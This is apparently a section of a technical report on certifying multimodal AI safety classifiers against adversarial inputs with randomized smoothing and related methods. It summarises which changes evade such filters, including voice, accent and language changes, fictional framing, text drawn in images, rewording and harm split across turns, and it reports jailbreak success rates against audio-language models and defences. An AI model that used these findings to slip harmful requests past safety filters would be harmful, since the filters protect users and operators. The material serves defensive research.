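The comparison is flawed because it applied a stricter threshold to subsampling than to hybrid smoothing. According to the appendix, no pair exceeded the subsampling threshold even though the average share was as high as 12 percent, so that threshold cannot have been 0.000046. The conclusion probably still holds. When each copy keeps half of the tokens, one changed token appears in half of the copies and can lower the share by up to 50 percentage points, so a 12 percent share is too small to guarantee anything. The average shares at the other settings are also too small.

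### Running time

Certifying a pair with 10,000 copies on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, took about 156 seconds with noise on the image only and about 500 seconds with noise on both channels. Running LLaVA-Guard takes nearly all of this time, and the certificate calculations add less than a second. The joint method takes longer because it evaluates several text budgets.

More efficient processing cut the time by about 30 percent without changing the certificate. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave weaker guarantees, with the average image radius falling from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens. The starting averages of 2.07 and 1.48 are far below the 3.76 and 3.07 in the main results, which again shows how much the averages depend on which inputs are selected.

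Such times are acceptable for an audit of a few hundred test cases, but not for screening uploads. Harmless uploads would take the longest, because establishing that a pair is below the threshold requires 100,000 copies, which would take more than seven minutes even at the fastest version's speed.

### Adding sound

Images and audio are easier to combine than images and text, because Gaussian noise works for both. Delattre and colleagues do not give a formula for combining images and audio, but one follows from the ordinary Gaussian proof.

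Suppose the operator adds independent Gaussian noise to the image with standard deviation σ₁ and to the waveform with standard deviation σ₂. Dividing every pixel value by σ₁ and every sound sample by σ₂ turns the pair into one long list of numbers, all with noise of standard deviation 1. An attacker who changes the image by ε₁ and the sound by ε₂ moves this list by a distance given by Pythagoras's theorem. The verdict "unsafe" is therefore certain as long as

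√( (ε₁/σ₁)² + (ε₂/σ₂)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ).

For two sensors with separate noise levels, the main theorem of Huang and colleagues contains the same root of a sum of squares.

With a vote share of 0.90, a majority threshold, σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.02, the right-hand side is 1.28. The guarantee then covers an image change of up to 0.64 alone or a sound change of up to 0.026 alone. If the attacker changes the image by 0.4, the guarantee still covers a sound change of up to 0.020. If both changes are the same fraction of their separate radii, the guarantee covers them up to 71 percent of each radius.

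In the formulas for hybrid smoothing, the size of the image change appears only in the ratio r/σ. Replacing that ratio with the root of the sum of the squared ratios for image and sound gives a certificate for simultaneous changes to text, image and sound. With the low threshold, β = 0.25 and a vote share of 0.90, it would cover one appended token, an image change of 0.5 and a sound change of about 0.074. For a one-second recording with an RMS of 1, this sound change is noise 65 dB below the recording.

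No published experiment appears to have tested either formula on pictures with sound. The audio-visual test by Wang and colleagues used subsampling, and Huang and colleagues worked with cameras and LiDAR. It is therefore unclear how large the vote share would be in practice. It could be small if a harmful combination of a caption, a picture and a voice depends on one detail in each, because all three details would have to survive the noise in the same copy.

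## What else a certificate would have to cover

The joint certificates for text, images and sound cover an attacker who changes a few tokens and adds faint noise. An attacker can also rotate a picture, write the request on it, speak the request in another accent, or spread it over several messages. A guarantee over all channels would have to specify each kind of change and its limit, and apply to a single filter that withstands them all.

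### One filter for many kinds of change

Existing certificates apply to different filters, because erase-and-check, masking and Gaussian smoothing each turn a base classifier into a new classifier. A proof for one of these new classifiers doesn't carry over to the others.

An operator who only needs to protect the "unsafe" label can still combine the filters by running all of them and blocking an input if any filter flags it. Suppose filter k provably flags every version of a harmful input x in the perturbation set Sₖ. If an altered version lies in at least one of these sets, at least one filter flags it, so the combined guarantee covers the union of the sets.

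Using several filters increases the total computing time and can increase false alarms. Five filters that each flag 1 percent of harmless inputs may together block up to 5 percent of them.

The union does not include mixtures of changes. If an attacker rotates a picture and also puts a sticker on it, the result may be one that neither change could produce alone. Covering it requires a joint proof, like the one by Delattre and colleagues for text and images. Each filter also has to take the text, image and sound together, or the combined filters will miss harm that arises only from the interaction between those inputs.

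In the following table, "not certified" means that no method described so far covers the change, although someone may have proved a narrower case.

| Change to a harmful input | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few tokens added, replaced or deleted | Certified | Erase-and-check covers added tokens, and random masking, replacement or deletion covers a few edits |
| Faint noise over an image | Certified | Gaussian smoothing covers it, with radii well below common attack budgets |
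| A few appended tokens and faint image noise together | Certified | Hybrid smoothing covers both, again with small budgets |
| A patch on an image | Partly certified | Masking covers one patch, up to a size the operator chooses in advance |
| Rotation and scaling | Partly certified | Proofs exist, but results for rotating large photographs are weak and rest on sampled angles |
| Text drawn inside an image | Not certified | A small label may count as a patch, but new wording or lettering can change far more pixels |
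| Noise over a recording | Partly certified | Certificates exist for keywords, everyday sounds and speakers, but apparently not for safety classifiers |
| Sound appended to a recording | Partly certified | The erase-and-check proof carries over, but the operator still has to measure detection on shortened recordings |
| A different voice, accent or language | Not certified | The change is far too large for any waveform radius |
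| Rewording | Not certified | A paraphrase can replace every token |
| Harm split across turns or files | Not certified | Each part may be harmless, which leaves no "unsafe" verdict to protect |

An operator could use character-recognition software to extract the text in an image and pass it to a certified text classifier. But as with other converters, an attacker may be able to change the extracted text, and the protected model still receives the image's pixels.

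### Why a larger radius would not help

Changes that preserve meaning can be very large in pixel or waveform distance. For example, a 224 by 224 image might show a harmful request in black letters on a white page, with the letters covering 5 percent of the pixels. Moving the text to an empty part of the page turns the old letters white and an equal number of white pixels black. Ten percent of the pixels then change by the full brightness range in all three colours, an ℓ2 distance of about 123. A majority vote over 10,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.6.

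Deleting the text changes half as many pixels as moving it and gives a distance of about 87. Any radius large enough to cover the moved text would also cover a blank page, so the classifier would have to label the blank page unsafe.

The same thing happens with sound. When two people say the same sentence, their waveforms hardly match sample by sample. If the recordings are equally loud, the distance between them is about √2 times the size of either one, equivalent to noise 3 dB louder than the speech. But the best median certificate for spoken keywords covers noise 66 dB below the speech. Silence is closer to the first recording than the second one is, so a radius that covered the second recording would also cover silence.

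To cover these changes, a certificate needs a differently shaped perturbation set that includes the moved text and the second speaker but excludes the blank page and the silence.

### Certificates for rotation and similar changes

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, built such a set for rotations by adding noise to the angle of the picture. The procedure turns many copies by random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ degrees, and counts the votes. If at least a share p of the copies would get the label "unsafe", the label holds for every rotation of less than

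σ · Φ⁻¹(p) degrees.

With σ = 30 and p = 0.9, that is 38 degrees, however many pixels the rotation changes.

The proof is the Gaussian proof with angles in place of pixel values, and it requires that successive changes add up. Turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 has to give the same result as turning it by 30. Volume changes in decibels meet this condition, as long as the software doesn't clip or round the samples. Digital rotations don't, because after each one the software blends neighbouring pixels to fit the picture back onto a square grid, and blending twice gives a different picture from blending once.

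Fischer and colleagues repair the proof by bounding the ℓ2 distance between the image after two rotations and the image after the single equivalent rotation. They call this bound E. They then add pixel noise to every rotated copy and count its label only if that label has a certified pixel radius of at least E. If the bound fails for a share ρ of the random angles, the certified rotation becomes σΦ⁻¹(p − ρ).

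For large photographs, the method used 50 random rotations with 2,500 noisy versions of each, so each picture took 125,000 runs of the base classifier and about 100 seconds. It certified 50 percent of pictures against rotations of up to 30 degrees on Restricted ImageNet, a version with only ten classes, and 6 percent on the full ImageNet. These are corrected figures, because the code behind the originally published ones had a bug.

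The result on ImageNet is poor mainly because the base classifier labelled only 38 percent of the original pictures correctly, compared with 78 percent on Restricted ImageNet. The test was also demanding. With E = 1.35 and pixel noise of 0.55, a rotated copy counted only if more than 99.3 percent of its noisy versions would get the same label.

Even the 50 percent is not fully proven. Finding the worst angle an attacker could choose took too much computation on large pictures, so Fischer and colleagues used the worst of ten random angles. They acknowledge that the certificate formally holds only against attackers who choose their angles at random. The limit E also holds for only about 99 percent of ordinary pictures, and an attacker could look for one where it fails.

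Certifying a picture that an attacker may already have altered is even harder, because the operator has to reconstruct every original it could have come from. This worked on small handwritten digits, but on ImageNet pictures the reconstruction was so imprecise that the estimates of E were around 40, and a usable value is 2 or less. An operator who tests a filter in advance avoids this problem by starting from the harmful originals. When Fischer and colleagues set the limit separately for each original and used 200 rotations, they certified 16 percent of ImageNet pictures at 30 degrees, again with sampled angles.

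Later work covers more transformations. *TSS* (2020) gives a general framework for certifying them by smoothing. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA that checks networks against small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of scale. The tool bounds the network's output directly instead of taking votes, as smoothing does. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with changes of perspective, such as those in a photograph of a page taken at an angle.

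All of these changes follow a formula with a few adjustable numbers. *GSmooth* (2022) criticizes earlier smoothing methods for working only on simple transformations with convenient mathematical properties. No such formula generates every paraphrase of a sentence. Voice-changing software has adjustable settings, but a proof about its output would not cover a real person with a different accent.

### Using prompts to describe a change

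Yang and colleagues describe the change in words, so they don't need a formula for it. For a picture of gyoza, the user writes one prompt for a photo of gyoza and another for a photo of triangular gyoza. The embeddings of the two prompts define a plane. The method gradually rotates the part of the picture's embedding that lies in this plane towards the second prompt's embedding, and leaves the rest unchanged.

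At an angle φ along the path, the difference between CLIP's scores for two labels is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C depend on the picture and the prompts. Setting this to zero gives the exact points at which the label can change. In the example, the label stays "gyoza" for 77 percent of the path and then becomes "samosa". An operator could use the same method to check how long a violent photograph stays "unsafe" on the way to a cartoon version.

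But the certificate covers a path through embedding space, and a real cartoon of the scene may not lie on that path. Yang and colleagues compared their paths with paths fitted to real pictures by measuring how much of each path kept the original label. The average difference was 11 percentage points for the colour of cars and 27 for the viewpoint on aircraft. Some other differences were zero, but Yang and colleagues warn that this can happen because the label never changes on the path fitted to real pictures.

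They also give a version that allows for mismatch. If the real embedding can be up to δ away from the path, a label with embedding u is safe against a label with embedding v as long as its score is higher by more than δ‖u − v‖. All embeddings have length 1, so the difference in scores cannot exceed ‖u − v‖, and the method cannot certify anything once δ reaches 1. In their definition, δ has to cover the distance between any matching picture and caption, so the method can certify a label only if every such pair has a cosine similarity above 0.5.

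Yang and colleagues assumed a range of values for δ rather than measuring it on real pictures. Their method helps find which changes confuse a classifier, but an attacker doesn't have to follow the path.

### The same request in another voice

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (National Taiwan University, May 2026) tested ten open audio-language models on 100 harmful requests converted to synthetic speech. With a neutral voice, the models gave harmful help in 7.1 percent of cases. The paper also tested 20 versions of each request that differed in language, accent, emotion, speed and the speaker's apparent age and sex. At least one of the 20 versions got a harmful answer in 45.8 percent of cases.

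Luck over repeated attempts is unlikely to explain the increase, because the models always chose the most probable next token and so should answer the same recording the same way. But the increase doesn't mean that a typical accent makes a model six times as likely to comply, since one success in 20 was enough to count. It also can't be attributed to the voice alone, because only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English and the others used machine translations of the request.

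Other studies also find that safety depends on how a request is delivered. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the same 246 harmful requests as text and as speech. The models complied with 17.0 percent of the written requests and 21.5 percent of the spoken ones. Accents from outside the United States tended to increase compliance. Part of the accent effect may come from the software that generates the speech. In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) measured about 11 percent compliance when voices built for other languages read English, but only 2.5 percent when the voices were trained on accented English.

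The Taiwanese team also tested two defences. One was VoiceShield, an input guard that classifies each recording before it reaches the model. The other was a prompt with instructions to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones normally.

| | No defence | Input guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help, plain request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Harmful help, role-play or fictional framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
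| Harmful help, any of 20 deliveries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Harmful help, any of 20 signal edits, such as pitch or echo | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmful help, average of all six test conditions | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The guard made almost no difference when the attacker could try 20 deliveries. It may still have blocked many individual recordings, because the attack counted as a success if even one got through.

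Both defences made the models less useful. The guard raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 17.1 to 30.7 percent. Since a guard can only add refusals, it blocked about 16 percent of the harmless requests that the models would have answered. With the defensive prompt, the models refused nearly half of all harmless requests.

The result for plain requests matters most for certification. The guard reduced harmful answers from 71 to 44 per 1,000 requests, so it missed most of the requests that the models answered. If a smoothed version of the guard also labelled those recordings safe, it would produce no "unsafe" verdict to certify for them.

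These results come from synthetic speech in a controlled setting. The team did not test commercial systems, natural recordings or conversations with several turns.

A classifier that works from transcripts may have an advantage here. The team ran a speech recognizer on 40 English recordings in varied voices and found an average word error rate of 2.3 percent. For 95 percent of the recordings, the rate was at most 10 percent, or one or two wrong words in a request of average length. An edit-distance certificate for two words would probably cover most such transcripts. But the sample was small, and another voice could cause more errors. Translation changes nearly every word, so a certificate for the English request doesn't cover a Korean version of it.

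### Conversations and sets of files

When an attacker spreads a request over several harmless messages, a certificate has to start from a conversation or set of files that the classifier labels unsafe as a whole. The monitor tested by Pratap and colleagues often failed to apply that label.

Erase-and-check could then protect against padding. The operator would delete whole messages instead of tokens and block the conversation if the classifier labels any shortened version unsafe. Testing every way to remove up to two messages from a 12-message conversation takes 79 checks. If an attacker adds two distracting messages to a harmful conversation of ten, one of the checks will be on the original ten.

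This does not cover an attacker who divides the same request differently, because no deletion restores the original messages. It also fails if some of the messages are in an earlier conversation that the filter doesn't keep.

### What the operator has to hold fixed

A certificate applies to one exact function, and a deployed safety classifier has many parts that can change. NVIDIA's *Adding Safety Checks to Multimodal Data*, a tutorial for developers, shows a typical setup. A vision model with 90 billion parameters receives the user's text and image, along with a written policy of 13 categories, from violent crimes to elections. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of its reply. The tutorial demonstrates this with one harmless street scene and one picture of a car break-in, and makes no claim about adversarial robustness.

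Rewording the policy or adding a fourteenth category creates a new classifier, as changing a CLIP prompt does, so the operator has to certify it again. The same is true of a new model version, even if the provider keeps the old name. Ugare and colleagues' incremental method could save some of this work if the old and new versions rarely disagree on noisy copies of an input.

The certificate also has to specify how the software interprets the model's replies. If the model writes something other than "safe" or "unsafe", the operator should count that reply the same way during certification and in use.

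Preprocessing is part of the function being certified. Fischer and colleagues note that it does not affect their guarantee as long as the operator applies it consistently. Suppose a filter shrinks an upload of 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels. Averaging divides the ℓ2 size of any change by at least four, so a certified radius of 1.6 for the small image covers changes of up to 6.4 in the upload. If a software update keeps one pixel from each block instead, the guarantee for the upload falls to 1.6.

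The filter and the protected model must also receive the same file. NVIDIA notes that some vision models accept a web address in place of an image. If the filter and the protected model each download the image, whoever controls the address can send them different images, and a certificate for the filter's copy would not protect the model.

The false-alarm rate belongs in the specification because it depends on the same thresholds as the radius. If one upload in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that catches every harmful upload but flags 1 percent of harmless ones produces about ten false alarms for each correct one.

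### Errors over a million inputs

Delattre et al. and Fischer et al. both allow a 1 percent chance of error for each certificate. That may be acceptable for a test set of a few hundred inputs, but among a million certified inputs, the expected number of wrong certificates could reach 10,000.

A much stricter error level reduces the certified radius only a little. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius is 3.3σ at an error level of 1 percent and 2.9σ at one in 100 million. At the stricter level, the expected number of wrong certificates in a million is at most 0.01. With 9,000 "unsafe" votes out of 10,000, the same change reduces the radius from 1.24σ to 1.19σ.

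The error level α affects the calculation only through its logarithm. After n unanimous votes, the share of noisy copies that might get a different label is at most about ln(1/α)/n. Making α a million times smaller, from 1 percent to one in 100 million, multiplies this bound by only four.

If a certificate depends on several votes, the operator has to divide the permitted error among them. Fischer and colleagues allow 1 percent in total and reserve half of it for the votes on pixel noise. They split that half equally among 50 rotated copies, so each gets 0.01 percent. An operator who combines five certified filters would likewise give each a fifth of the total.

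A strict error level also matters when the filter is in use, because an attacker can upload the same picture many times. Suppose the filter lets an input through only if the votes show, at error level α, that the true share of "unsafe" votes is below the decision threshold. If the picture is within the certified radius of a harmful original, each upload gets through with probability at most α. With α at 1 percent, an attacker who uploads the picture 100 times has up to a 63 percent chance of getting it through at least once, if the filter draws fresh noise each time. With α at one in 100 million, that chance is at most about one in a million.

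### Are small budgets worth certifying?

Cullen and colleagues doubt that today's certificates improve security, and the small certified radii for image noise and spoken keywords support them.

Attackers may not need noise at all. If faint noise fails, they can put the request into a fictional frame instead. In the Taiwanese evaluation, this worked in 38 percent of cases without a defence and took about 12 seconds per request, including the model's answer.

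*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* argues that robustness within even a small perturbation budget is a minimum requirement. A certificate permanently rules out every attack within its radius. Noise attacks are worth ruling out because software can produce them automatically and a human reviewer may not notice them, whereas a reviewer can at least read a reworded request.

A certificate's usefulness depends on whether it covers the smallest change that fools the classifier. Certificates for appended text often do, since erase-and-check with a limit of 20 tokens covers the 12-token attack that defeated DistilBERT used alone. Image certificates don't yet do this, because an attacker can add noise that exceeds the certified radius but is still hard to see.

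Certification can also expose a weak classifier, even if the radius is too small to stop an attacker. It runs the classifier on thousands of randomly altered copies of an input, which shows whether the verdict depends on accidental details. Fischer and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind, rotating each picture by 100 random angles of up to 30 degrees and keeping the worst result. Accuracy fell from 76 to 56 percent for an ordinary ImageNet classifier and from 91 to 26 percent for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Voting over random rotations restored accuracy to 76 and 85 percent, although without a certificate. An operator choosing between two safety classifiers could run the same test on harmful pictures and reject one that stops detecting a weapon when the photograph is tilted.
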